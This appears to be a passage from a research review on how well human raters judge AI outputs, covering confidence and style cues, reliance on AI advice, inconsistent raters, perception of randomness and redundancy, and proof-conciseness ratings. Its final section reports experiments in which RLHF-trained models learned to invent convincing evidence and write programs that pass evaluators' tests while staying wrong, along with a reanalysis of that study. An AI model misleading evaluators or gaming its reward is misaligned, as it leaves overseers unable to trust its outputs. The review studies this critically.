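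For the main experiment, the researchers used four hidden instructions to change the models' style: respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", be cautious and uncertain, use technical language, or use words suitable for a child. A third group of crowdworkers rated the style of the outputs and confirmed that the instructions had worked. Because changing the style might also change the real number of errors, the three researchers checked 300 examples themselves for each kind of error.

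The crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was wider for assertive outputs and narrower for cautious ones. The crowdworkers also thought cautious outputs had more errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer, apparently because cautious outputs were shorter and made fewer claims.

Complex language did not have this effect. The researchers found fewer factual errors in complex outputs, but the crowdworkers' estimates hardly changed. The crowdworkers missed a real difference, which is less worrying than following a false cue.

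The main weakness is that the standard of comparison was the researchers' own annotations, which they made knowing what they were testing and acknowledge are not strictly unbiased. They would have overestimated the effect if they searched harder for errors in assertive outputs, and underestimated it if assertiveness made them miss errors too.

Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with the overall quality score, so a system selecting for high scores would also tend to select assertive outputs. The correlation doesn't show that assertiveness raised the scores, since good answers may come across as more assertive.

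### What readers infer from confidence and length

Trusting a confident speaker is sensible when confidence goes with knowledge. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested whether confidence goes with knowledge in language models. Their 301 participants read a model's answers to multiple-choice exam questions or trivia, usually with an explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The researchers also computed each model's confidence from its token probabilities, but participants did not see these confidence scores.

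To compare readers with models, they used a measure called the area under the curve (AUC). It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. With the models' ordinary explanations, the results were:

| Model | AUC of the model's own confidence | AUC of readers' confidence |
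|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The models' probabilities contained information about which answers were right, but most of it did not reach the readers. The readers' figures are close to the 60% in the example above, but they come from comparing answers to different questions. A rater who sees a right and a wrong answer to the same question side by side may do better.

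Readers also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. This may be partly because Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure. The models answered only 50% to 55% of the multiple-choice set correctly, so a reader who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy would look overconfident. The choice of questions would not explain why readers were so poor at separating right answers from wrong ones.

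In a second experiment, the researchers varied the wording and length of the explanations. An explanation could begin with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and it could be long, short or missing. Readers' confidence followed the wording closely for all three models. Longer explanations also raised confidence without helping readers tell correct answers from incorrect ones, so in this experiment length was the kind of cue that makes raters err together. The average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for answers without reasons.

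Developers could make the wording more informative. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's confidence. In those ratings, readers' confidence was better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Readers' answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate, presumably because knowing that an answer is doubtful does not reveal the right one.

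Readers interpreted the words "I am not sure" correctly. The larger fault was that the models' ordinary wording did not convey what it could have. But a rater cannot tell whether a particular model's tone is informative, and when it isn't, raters who trust it will be wrong about the same outputs.

### A conversational manner

Friendliness is a weaker sign of knowledge than confidence, but it also affects readers. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar ran a preregistered experiment with 477 people who thought they were helping to test a new health assistant. Each participant sent it one prompt from a prepared set and received false information. The assistant replied in either a highly conversational or a less conversational style, and participants rated its credibility.

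People trusted the conversational version more, even when it made absurd claims, such as that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, Penn State University). Liao and Sundar's explanation is that people tend to stereotype machines as mechanical and incapable of subjective judgement, but are less likely to apply that stereotype to a machine that gives chatty replies.

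The experiment also compared four approaches to verification. One group had no way to check the information, and another saw a small icon warning that it might be wrong. A third group had to click a button to check the evidence before continuing, and a fourth could choose whether to click it. The icon alone did not lower trust, which fell only among participants who clicked the button. Nearly half of those with a choice clicked it. Sceptical people are probably more likely to do so, which may explain part of the drop among those who chose to click. The required button largely avoids this problem.

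Because the assistant always gave false information, the experiment can't show whether a conversational manner makes people worse at telling true from false or more trusting of everything. The distinction matters less for preference ratings, because either effect would favour a false answer in a friendly style over a true answer in a dry one.

Yazan (2026) found that people continued to rely on a chatbot even when they could search the web. A warm style made users agree with the chatbot more often when it was wrong. Whether users checked an answer depended mainly on how much they already trusted chatbots, and much less on the answer itself. Consulting additional AI sources predicted higher accuracy, but traditional web search did not. Raters given a search button therefore can't be expected to use it on the answers that most need checking.

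### When people stop saying "I don't know"

A rater who can't tell whether a claim is true could decline to judge it. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) found that people rarely decline to answer when an AI answer is available. In five experiments with 3,132 participants in total, each person was asked the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an animated version of *Momo*, and could leave any unanswered. Some participants could consult an AI model that almost always got these questions wrong.

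In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could ask the AI. The second experiment replaced the AI's live replies with wrong answers collected in advance, and the rates were 44% without AI and 3% with it. In the remaining three experiments, half of the participants gained $0.10 for a correct answer, lost $0.10 for a wrong one, and gained or lost nothing for declining.

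| Experiment | Payment for accuracy | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Third | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Fourth | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Fourth | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fifth | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Fifth | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In the fourth experiment, participants got a reminder of the payment before every question. In the fifth, the AI's answer appeared without anyone asking for it, which made little difference. The fifth experiment most closely resembles a rater's situation, since a rater always has an output on the screen.

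The wrong advice also made people more confident. In the third experiment, the only one that measured confidence, the average rose from 29.6 to 75.9 on a 100-point scale without payment, and from 37.7 to 73.5 with payment. People with AI access gave fewer correct answers in total than people without it, so some must have dropped an answer they would have got right.

Payment reduced how often participants in the fourth experiment asked for AI advice, from an average of 5.27 of the six questions among those not playing for money to 4.53 among those who were. Paid participants still lost more money with AI than without it. If every answer that was neither correct nor withheld lost $0.10, they lost about six cents per question with AI and about half a cent without it.

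The mistakes harm majority votes mostly because they coincide. People who guess a turtle's colour on their own will presumably make different wrong guesses, but those who follow the AI repeat its mistakes. People who would otherwise have abstained also vote for the AI's wrong answers.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants' reliance on the advice can't have been sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the advice was almost always wrong. This seems too strong, since nobody told the participants how bad the advice was, and someone who had usually seen AI get facts right could reasonably have followed it. Newer models frequently answered most of the six questions correctly. The experiments show that people did not notice when their usual trust was misplaced, but they don't show how often people would decline to answer if the advice were usually right.

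### Inconsistent raters

If raters' errors were harmless noise, the same person would score the same thing differently on different days, in no particular direction. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for this in two collections of ratings, PRISM and PluriHarms. They took pairs of very similar items rated by the same person and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. About 20% of the pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms were inconsistent. One person rated the same exchange of greetings at 10, 50 and 100. Another rated the harm of two requests for help disabling a reactor's safety systems at 100 and 0, although the requests differed only in wording.

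These people may have had no settled opinion to report. Ghafouri and colleagues connect the pattern to decades of survey research in which many people answered questions they had no stable view on, and adding an "I don't know" option considerably changed the distribution of answers.

In PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful prompts were, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average. Removing the highly inconsistent raters from small groups changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent raters tend to be more permissive and that their inconsistency will not simply average out.

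The scale may partly explain that conclusion. A rater who scores nearly every prompt close to 100 has less room to be inconsistent than one who uses the middle of the scale, so consistency and high harm scores would be correlated even if nobody's judgement were biased. The data also contain no independent standard of harm, so they can't show whether the consistent raters were right. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing the other raters would improve a reward model.

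This result is indirect evidence about truth, because harmfulness is a different property with no agreed answer. But it does show that a majority label can depend heavily on which raters a developer keeps. The developer can't solve this by screening out certain kinds of people in advance, since demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency.

### Experts, time and money

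Most of the participants who judged truth in these experiments were lay readers working quickly for small sums. Steyvers and colleagues paid $8 for 40 multiple-choice questions, or about $12 an hour, which allows roughly a minute to read each explanation, judge it and answer the question. They told participants in the trivia experiments not to look anything up. One could fairly object that such experiments measure hurried guessing by people who don't know the subject.

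The participants lacked knowledge. On the multiple-choice questions, they adopted the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right 39% of the time. Their poor ability to tell right answers from wrong ones is therefore weak evidence of how a physicist would judge an answer about physics.

Haste is a weaker explanation. Marcoccia and colleagues describe experiments in which Shaw and Nave (2026) secretly varied an AI assistant's accuracy. People who consulted the assistant when it was wrong became less accurate and more confident, and neither time pressure nor payment for accuracy removed the pattern. Inattention also doesn't explain all of the mistakes. Nearly all the crowdworkers who underestimated factual errors had passed an attention check, and Ghafouri and colleagues report that raters who passed such checks were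 still inconsistent.

More detailed scoring forms may not solve the problem. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people evaluate several models' answers on separate criteria over three rounds. The evaluators often confused correctness with relevance, consistency and other criteria, and relied more on surface features as the tasks became denser. The researchers changed both the tasks and the scoring forms between rounds, so it's hard to say how much of this was due to density rather than fatigue or the new forms. But the confusion between criteria resembles what happened with the misplaced responses, where a bad impression affected judgements of fact.

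Expertise helps when it covers the exact claim being judged. The specialists who refereed AI-written proofs did much better than the teachers who checked EduPanel's scores, although the specialists also had more time and a known proof to compare with.

None of the style experiments described here gave specialists assertive and cautious versions of the same content, so it is uncertain how large the assertiveness effect would be in their own field. Hosking and colleagues expect it to be smaller with trained and well-motivated raters. Specialists should rely less on assertiveness when they already know the answer, but in a neighbouring field they may rely on it about as much as other readers do.

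The evidence on money is firmer, at least for small sums. In the fifth experiment, paying people for accuracy roughly doubled the share of correct answers among those with AI access, from 7% to 14%, but that was still about half the share among people without AI. In all three paid experiments, most of the drop in "I don't know" answers remained, though larger payments might do more.

Paying raters for accuracy also requires someone to know the right answers. A developer can mix questions with known answers into a batch and pay raters according to their performance on those, if raters can't tell which ones they are. This would reward careful checking in general, but it would reveal a shared mistake only if those questions included cases where the false answer was more persuasive.

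## Whether people can perceive randomness, redundancy and probability in a text

A rater who accepts a false claim often lacks a fact that isn't in the text. Patterns seem easier to judge, because a repeated phrase is there on the page. Since the early 1950s, psychologists have tested how well people see patterns, often using strings of two symbols whose regularity researchers can calculate. People notice repetition much more readily than alternation, and they are better at seeing that two patterns differ than at saying which one is random. There is less evidence about ordinary prose.

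### Strings that look random

Falk and Konold (1997), in *Making Sense of Randomness*, describe a string by its alternation rate, which is the share of steps at which the symbol changes. If a string has $n$ symbols and $r$ runs (unbroken stretches of one symbol), the rate is

$$\frac{r-1}{n-1}.$$

A sequence of fair coin flips switches between heads and tails about half the time. Two-symbol strings that switch 20% or 80% of the time are equally predictable, because someone who knows the switching rate and the previous symbol has 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the next symbol in either case, compared with 1 bit for the coin.

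People don't treat the two rates alike. Falk and Konold pooled three studies in which 491 people rated how random various strings looked, and rescaled the average ratings to run from 0 to 1:

| Alternation rate | Entropy per symbol, in bits | Rated randomness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| 0.3 | 0.88 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 0.7 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.24 |

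Strings that alternated on 70% of their steps looked the most random, and even those that alternated on 80% looked more random than typical coin flips. The same bias makes people see clusters in random events. During the bombing of London in the Second World War, for example, people refused to believe that the pattern of hits could be due to chance.

Falk and Konold's explanation is that people try to encode a string in their heads and call it random if they have trouble. To predict the trouble, they divide a string into chunks. A run of one symbol costs one point, and a stretch of alternation costs two, because the unit that repeats is twice as long. The score is the lowest total that any division gives. Take these two strings of 21 symbols:

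- XXXXXXOOOXXOOOOOOOXXX
- XXOXOXOXOXOOOXXOXOXOX

The string XXXXXXOOOXXOOOOOOOXXX changes symbol on 4 of its 20 steps. It can be dictated as "six X, three O, two X, seven O, three X", which scores 5 because each run counts as one point. The string XXOXOXOXOXOOOXXOXOXOX changes on 16 of its 20 steps. It can be dictated as "two X, OX four times, three O, two X, OX three times", which scores 7 because each of the two alternating stretches counts as two points. Both strings are 6 changes away from the 10 expected of a fair coin, but the second is harder to encode and looks more random.

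Across ten alternation rates, this score correlated with rated randomness at 0.95, compared with only 0.63 for entropy. The researchers also measured the difficulty directly by asking 80 people to memorise strings and another 80 to copy them in as few pieces as possible. Memorising time and copying difficulty each correlated at 0.94 with the randomness ratings, which came from a separate group. People memorising a string have every reason to use any regularity they can find, yet they found strings with rates of 0.6 and 0.7 harder than the less predictable strings with a rate of 0.5.

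These correlations are very high partly because each compares ten averages, which hide large differences between individuals. A small minority rate every string the same, correctly reasoning that a coin is equally likely to produce any of them. Falk and Konold also concede that a rival explanation fits their ratings. People may expect every short stretch of a random string to contain a balance of both symbols, and such strings are also the hardest to encode. People who copied the strings did not usually break them where the scoring rule would.

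### Regularities that people can detect

Griffiths and Tenenbaum, in *From Algorithmic to Subjective Randomness*, turn their idea that people infer a string's source into a formula for the apparent randomness of a string $X$:

$$\text{random}(X)=\log_2\frac{P(X\mid\text{random})}{P(X\mid\text{regular})}.$$

For a string of $n$ coin flips, the numerator is $2^{-n}$. The denominator depends on what counts as regular. If it is $2^{-K(X)}$, where $K(X)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity, then the measure equals $K(X)-n$, and any string that a short program can print counts as regular.

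Griffiths and Tenenbaum reject that choice as too generous. A computer's random-number generator can be a very short program, so its output has low Kolmogorov complexity, but people are very unlikely to tell it from coin flips. They therefore replace the all-purpose computer with simpler machines, which differ in the kind of memory they have:

| Machine | Memory | What it can detect | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
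| Finite-state automaton | Its current state only | A short motif that repeats | HTHTHTHT |
| Pushdown automaton | A stack, which returns the latest item first | Also mirror symmetry, with or without swapping H and T | THTHHTHT |
| Queue automaton | A queue, which returns the earliest item first | Repeating motifs and exact duplication | HHHTHHHT |
| Stack automaton | A stack that it can read at any depth | All of these | |

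With suitable settings, the finite-state automaton reproduces Falk and Konold's score exactly. The double weight the score gives to alternation then follows from assuming that regular sources in the world tend to repeat short motifs and that longer motifs are less likely.

The researchers tested which machine people resemble by asking 40 MIT students to judge whether strings of eight coin flips came from a fair coin or some other process. Half of the students saw each string whole. Their answers fitted the stack automaton best, with a correlation of 0.83 between predicted and actual classifications, against 0.69 for the finite-state automaton. The other students saw one symbol at a time, each for 0.3 seconds. For them, adding duplication to the model improved the fit, but adding symmetry made no statistically significant difference.

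The way a string is presented affects which of its regularities people notice. Reading a long answer is presumably closer to seeing symbols one at a time than all at once, although a reader can look back. A page of prose is very different from eight coin flips, but the general argument still applies. A compressor can exploit any regularity its program can represent, including many that no reader would notice, so a highly compressible text may look irregular.

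### Seeing a difference and naming it

People might be able to tell random patterns from regular ones but call the wrong one random. Zhao, Hahn and Osherson (2014) tested these two abilities separately in *Perception and Identification of Random Events*. They showed 40 students square grids of 3,600 blue and green dots for 1.5 seconds each. Half of each grid was random, and the other half had a fixed alternation rate between 0 and 1.

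Twenty of the students were asked only whether the border between the halves was vertical or horizontal, with no mention of randomness, and were right 87.4% of the time. The other twenty saw the halves with a gap between them and were asked to pick the random one. They were right 75.4% of the time. At an alternation rate of 0.56, the first group found the border 59% of the time, slightly more often than chance, but the second group picked the random half only 40% of the time, so they usually mistook the over-alternating half for the random one.

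A second experiment used lines that rotated in small random or regular steps, like the hand of a clock. Accuracy was 71.6% for finding the border and 57.1% for identifying which half was random. At a rate of 0.58, people identified the random half correctly only 20% of the time.

Low accuracy at naming random strings need not mean that people have a faulty concept of randomness, because a random string is often weak evidence about its source. Suppose a reader sees 21 symbols and wonders whether they come from a fair coin or from a source with some fixed alternation rate. If the reader considers all rates from 0 to 1 equally likely for that source, a string that changes symbol $k$ times in 20 steps gives odds in favour of the coin of

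$$\frac{21\binom{20}{k}}{2^{20}}.$$

The odds in favor of the coin are highest for strings with ten changes, at only 3.7 to 1, whereas a string that alternates perfectly gives odds of about 50,000 to 1 against the coin. The odds differ this much because a source with an unknown rate of alternation can easily produce a random-looking string, but a coin almost never produces a perfect pattern. Even an ideal reasoner would therefore often be unsure about short strings that came from a coin. If the other source were known to alternate 60% of the time, the best possible guesser would still be right only 67% of the time on strings of this length.

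This reply works well for short strings but not for the grids, where each half had 1,800 dots. Zhao and colleagues calculated that a program comparing alternation rates would find the border 97.2% of the time and identify the random half 98.2% of the time. The grids therefore contained enough evidence for both tasks, and identifying the random half was no harder than finding the border. Weak evidence should also make people guess at random, so it doesn't explain why they consistently preferred the wrong half.

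A wrong expectation might explain this. If regular processes in daily life mostly produce clusters, people could reasonably take the less clustered of two patterns for the random one, although in this experiment that was a mistake. Feedback corrected it fairly easily. When the researchers told a new group after every trial whether its answer was right, its naming accuracy over 510 trials was as good as its counterpart's accuracy at finding borders. Feedback did not improve border-finding. By analogy, raters asked which of two texts is more random or repetitive may do better after seeing examples with known answers than after reading a definition.

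Zhao and colleagues also tested Falk and Konold's explanation and found at least one class of patterns for which the difficulty of encoding a pattern didn't predict how often people called it random. Encoding difficulty is a good guide to how people judge simple two-symbol strings, but it can't be the only basis for judging randomness.

### Predicting English

Ordinary text has far more structure than a string of coin flips, and fluent readers know much of it without having studied it. In 1951 Claude Shannon used this knowledge to estimate the entropy of English by having people guess a hidden text one character at a time, with repeated guesses until they were right. In one sample of 102 characters, the first guess was correct for 79.

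The numbers of guesses encode the text, because someone who guessed in exactly the same order as the reader could recover every character from them. Most of the numbers are 1, so the list takes few bits to store. Shannon estimated that English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter when the reader has seen the previous hundred letters, compared with about 4.75 bits if all 26 letters and the space were equally likely. The game shows that readers know a lot about what is likely to come next, but Shannon never asked them to state a probability.

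*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) compared people with language models at guessing the next token in text from the web. Sixty players made 18,530 guesses and were right 29% of the time. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time, and GPT-Neo-125M, a tiny model even in 2022, beat every player. Practice made little difference. Seven players made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and stayed near the average.

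Part of the gap between people and models may arise because tokens are often fragments of words, which people don't usually think in. The gap narrowed considerably when Shlegeris and colleagues counted only whole-word tokens, although this also excluded many rare names, which models know better than people do.

A single best guess doesn't show how likely a person thinks the other options are. The usual measure for a whole distribution is perplexity, $2^L$, where $L$ is the average surprisal per token in bits. A predictor with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. No one can write down probabilities for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, so the researchers estimated human perplexity indirectly.

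They showed players a passage and two possible next tokens, one real and one written by the small model GPT-2, and asked how likely each was to be the real one. Each answer gives a ratio between two of the player's probabilities, and enough ratios determine the probabilities themselves. If $h(x)$ is the probability that a person gives to token $x$, and $y$ is the real token, then

$$h(y)=\frac{1}{\sum_x h(x)/h(y)},$$

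because all the probabilities add up to 1. For example, if there were only three possible tokens and the person thought the other two were 0.6 and 0.4 times as likely as the real one, the sum would be 2 and the real token's probability would be one half. Asking about all 50,000 tokens was impossible, so the researchers used a sample that GPT-2 had generated and gave each answer a weight that corrected for GPT-2's preferences.

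Players could also have gained points by working out which token GPT-2 would write. To prevent this, the researchers adjusted a logarithmic scoring rule so that players did best by reporting their own ratio, whatever they thought GPT-2 would do.

The estimated human perplexity was higher than that of GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million parameters. This is weaker evidence than the guessing results because the estimate comes from only 120 passages and assumes that all players share the same expectations. The players could also choose only from eleven probabilities between 1% and 99%, and some found the scoring hard to understand. Shlegeris and colleagues think the perplexity was high partly because people have trouble stating calibrated probabilities. However, their method tends to underestimate the perplexity of any predictor that differs from GPT-2, which would make the players seem better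 at prediction than they are.

Current models predict text much better than GPT-3 did, so the gap between people and models in prediction is surely larger now. Raters therefore can't reproduce a model's code length by introspection. They may still be good at recognising sound writing, which needs a different skill. People wrote more coherent text than GPT-2 even though they were worse at prediction, because a writer needs to find only one reasonable continuation rather than weigh all the plausible ones, as a predictor must. Better prediction also wouldn't help raters notice low diversity if they read one output at a time. A measure called HUSE is meant to address this by combining human judgements with the model's own probabilities.

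### Judging how much of a proof is padding

People might be better at judging redundancy in the everyday sense, meaning text that an editor could cut, than at judging token probabilities. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2026) tested this as part of ProofRank, a benchmark that compares the quality of correct proofs. The benchmark contains 382 competition problems with known final answers. Besides conciseness, it measures how much calculation a proof needs, how easy it is to follow, how varied a model's proofs are, and whether the model can use a requested method.

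For conciseness, a language model shortens each proof as much as it can without changing the logical argument. If $|p|$ is the number of English words in the original and $|\tilde p|$ the number in the shortened version, the ratio is

$$C(p)=\frac{|p|}{|\tilde p|}.$$

A proof that is shortened from 600 words to 400 has a ratio of 1.5. The benchmark treats two proofs as equally concise when their ratios differ by no more than 10% of the larger ratio. Dividing by the shortened length matters because some arguments need more words than others, so a long proof may contain no padding. But the measure counts only words, so it could miss unnecessary equations.

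The average ratio was 1.43 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 1.46 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 3.51 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose proofs often restated the goal and repeated the result at the end. The measure seems fairly stable. When a second model shortened the proofs, it cut more text, but the ranking of the models that wrote them was nearly the same. An automatic check found 94.1% of the shortened proofs fully equivalent to the originals, and excluding the rest hardly changed the ratings.

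A low ratio does not indicate correctness. Petrov and colleagues compare only correct proofs, because wrong ones are often short and simple. Including the wrong ones lowered the conciseness rating of GPT-5.6 Sol, the most accurate model, by 375 points and raised that of the much less accurate Step-3.5-Flash by 303. Asking for brevity also led models to leave out steps the proof needed. A strong request lowered accuracy by a median of 10.9 percentage points, and a mild one by 5.5.

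Three of the researchers and an outside annotator with International Mathematical Olympiad-level experience compared pairs of proofs to see whether people could make the same judgements. Two people judged 62 of the pairs on each question. Their agreement on a pair was scored as 100% if they gave the same answer, 50% if only one of them declared a tie, and 0% if they chose opposite proofs.

| Quality | Average agreement |
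|---|---|
| Insightfulness | 85.1% |
| Computational ease | 84.8% |
| Elegance | 83.0% |
| Cognitive simplicity | 80.7% |
| Conciseness | 58.2% |

Agreement on conciseness was 58.2%, which isn't clearly better than chance, since the standard error with 62 pairs is about six percentage points. Two people who choose at random would score 50% if they never declare a tie, and $(1+t^2)/2$ if each declares a tie with probability $t$. Random answers would therefore reach 80% only if people declared ties on more than three quarters of the pairs, so ties probably don't explain the high agreement on the other qualities.

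The low agreement is surprising because elegance and insight sound much more subjective than conciseness. The annotators said afterwards that they had often tried to estimate the benchmark's own ratio. Petrov and colleagues conclude that people can't do this reliably without a systematic way to find the redundant parts, and use the result to justify an automatic measure.

People can recognize redundancy, at least in easy cases. In one pair, two proofs of a geometry problem followed the same steps, but one had 491 words and the other had 987, many of them commentary on the preceding algebra. Both annotators called the longer proof more verbose and declared a tie on every other question. They weren't judging by word count alone. In another pair, the proofs were within 60 words of each other, and both annotators still picked the same one as more verbose. Across the whole study, a rule that always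 called the shorter proof more concise matched the annotators only 42.3% of the time.

Petrov and colleagues suspect that many of the pairs judged twice contained very similar proofs, which could also have lowered agreement. But people agreed on the other qualities of the same pairs, so the proofs would have to be similar in redundancy in particular. That seems unlikely when the models' average ratios differ so much. The study does not report whether agreement was higher for pairs with very different ratios, which would have tested this explanation.

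The wording of the question is a better explanation. The form asked which proof was "more verbose", and a proof can be verbose in several ways. On a problem about counting divisors, two models took different routes to the answer and padded their proofs in different places. The annotators disagreed about which proof was more verbose, apparently because they weighted the two kinds of padding differently. A reader could see all the padding in both proofs and still have no obvious way to combine it into one judgment of verbosity.

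The shortening ratio does add it up, but it matched the annotators' choices only 59.9% of the time. Petrov and colleagues consider this about as good as one could expect, given how rarely the annotators agreed with each other. The best possible figure is somewhat higher. Ignoring ties, if two annotators make independent mistakes and agree 58.2% of the time, each is right about 70% of the time, so a perfect measure would match them about 70% of the time. With so few pairs, the ten-point shortfall could be chance, or the ratio could be measuring something slightly different from what the annotators judged.

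Estimating the ratio by eye is also hard, because a reader has to imagine the shortest version of each proof and compare the lengths of those versions. When two proofs use the same argument, the shorter one shows roughly what the longer one could be cut to, but the reader has no such guide when the arguments differ. A fairer test would add a known amount of padding to one proof, ask people which version has more padding, and then measure how much their accuracy falls when the two proofs use different arguments.

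## Whether training on ratings makes models more convincing than correct

Rater errors matter more once a developer trains a model on the ratings. A rater who is too easily impressed by confident answers gives some wrong scores, and a model trained on those scores may learn to sound confident.

### Two ways to earn a high rating

Suppose a reward model gives an answer 2 points for being true and 1 point for sounding sure. RLHF raises the average reward, but it also penalises the model for moving away from the probabilities it started with. If $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $r$ the reward and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty, the ideal result of training is

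$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

With $\beta=1$, and if truth and confidence are unrelated at the start, training multiplies the odds of a true answer by $e^2$ (about 7.4) and the odds of a confident one by $e$ (about 2.7):

| Question | True, before | True, after | Confident, before | Confident, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 50% | 88% | 50% | 73% |
| Hard | 1% | 7% | 50% | 73% |

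On the familiar question, training on ratings increases truth more than confidence. On the hard question, it increases truth much less than confidence, even though truth earns twice the reward, because the starting model almost never produces a true answer and can more easily produce a confident one.

Suppose raters accept 40% of hesitant wrong answers and 60% of confident ones. If training raises the confident share of wrong answers from half to three quarters, the false positive rate rises from 50% to 55%, even if the model also becomes slightly more accurate. Accuracy would fall only if raters rewarded a cue that conflicted with the truth, such as agreement with a mistaken user.

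### An experiment with human evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. The questions came from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset with passages of about 5,000 tokens. In the second, the model wrote programs for problems from APPS, and a program counted as correct if it passed every test supplied with the problem (34 on average).

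For QuALITY, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena (now Arena). They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model for APPS, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This was meant to imitate people, who in a pilot study had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests. The reward's correlation with human verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between two humans.

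Evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which, and they earned more money for correct verdicts. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each QuALITY answer and could consult the passage. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it.

| Task and reward | False positive rate, before | False positive rate, after | Rise, in percentage points |
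|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, judgements of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 |
| QuALITY, Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 |
| APPS, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 |

The increases of 24.1% and 18.3% in the abstract are in percentage points. The relative increases are 59% and 62%. Evaluators' overall approval rate also rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the set-up, while correctness hardly changed.

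The evaluators put at least as much effort into judging the trained model. Readers used their full three minutes both before and after training, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. Their comments suggest that the outputs had changed. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended up defending the other. After training, it argued consistently and invented more convincing evidence. Its programs became harder to read and better at passing the evaluators' own tests. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, while the untrained model's more readable attempt passed 58.3%.

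When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, accuracy improved and the false positive rate rose much less. This suggests that the problem comes from the reward rather than from reinforcement learning in general.

### The reanalysis

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll had intended to build on this experiment but found serious problems in its code, which they report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026). In the QuALITY task, the reward models scored each answer and argument without seeing the passage, so they could reward an answer for sounding plausible but could not check it against the passage.

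The model in training didn't see the whole passage either, because the code cut it to about 480 tokens. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to choose the right answer. In the formula above, the first fault removes almost all of the reward for truth, and the second leaves the model mostly guessing, though it can still improve the cue.

Models trained with this code gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time, which was the first sign of a problem. The released model from before reinforcement learning already answered B in 88.5% of cases.

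Chandna and colleagues corrected one of the three set-ups, QuALITY with the reward model trained on Arena votes. They gave both models the full passage, which required switching from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. In the original experiment, it had stayed close to 50%, the rate expected from guessing.

To separate the causes, they kept the new model and prompts but removed the passage again. Accuracy stayed near chance, so access to the passage explains most of the improvement. They also report that "reward hacking" had already disappeared in this run, but they define it as reward rising while accuracy falls. A model whose reward rises while its accuracy stays near chance has still learned to increase its reward by some means other than being correct.

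The reanalysis also has gaps, partly because the computing budget was small. It collected no new human judgements and did not rerun the other QuALITY set-up or the programming task. In that task, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that evaluators found hard to read.

Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, or that this has happened in products trained on users' reactions. But they doubt that the experiment is much evidence about standard RLHF with hired annotators, and they think flaws in the experiment inflated the effect.

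The original team replied that the flawed rewards were part of the design. They argued that real raters often lack the time to check a long source, so a reward model without the passage imitates them realistically. They added that truncation is common in reinforcement learning software, and that they had never explicitly rewarded deception. The point about raters is somewhat persuasive, but it doesn't explain why the model being trained should also be unable to read the passage. The paper had also presented its set-up as standard practice without mentioning either restriction.

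The evidence supports a narrower claim than the paper's title. Evaluators did accept more wrong answers from the model after training, and the reanalysis doesn't dispute those measurements. The results show that when a reward can't detect truth, a model can learn arguments that persuade both people and the reward model, which was not obvious in advance. They don't show that RLHF has this effect when the model can find the right answer and the reward model can recognise it. The reanalysis probably weakens the programming result least, since passing two tests is some evidence that a program works.

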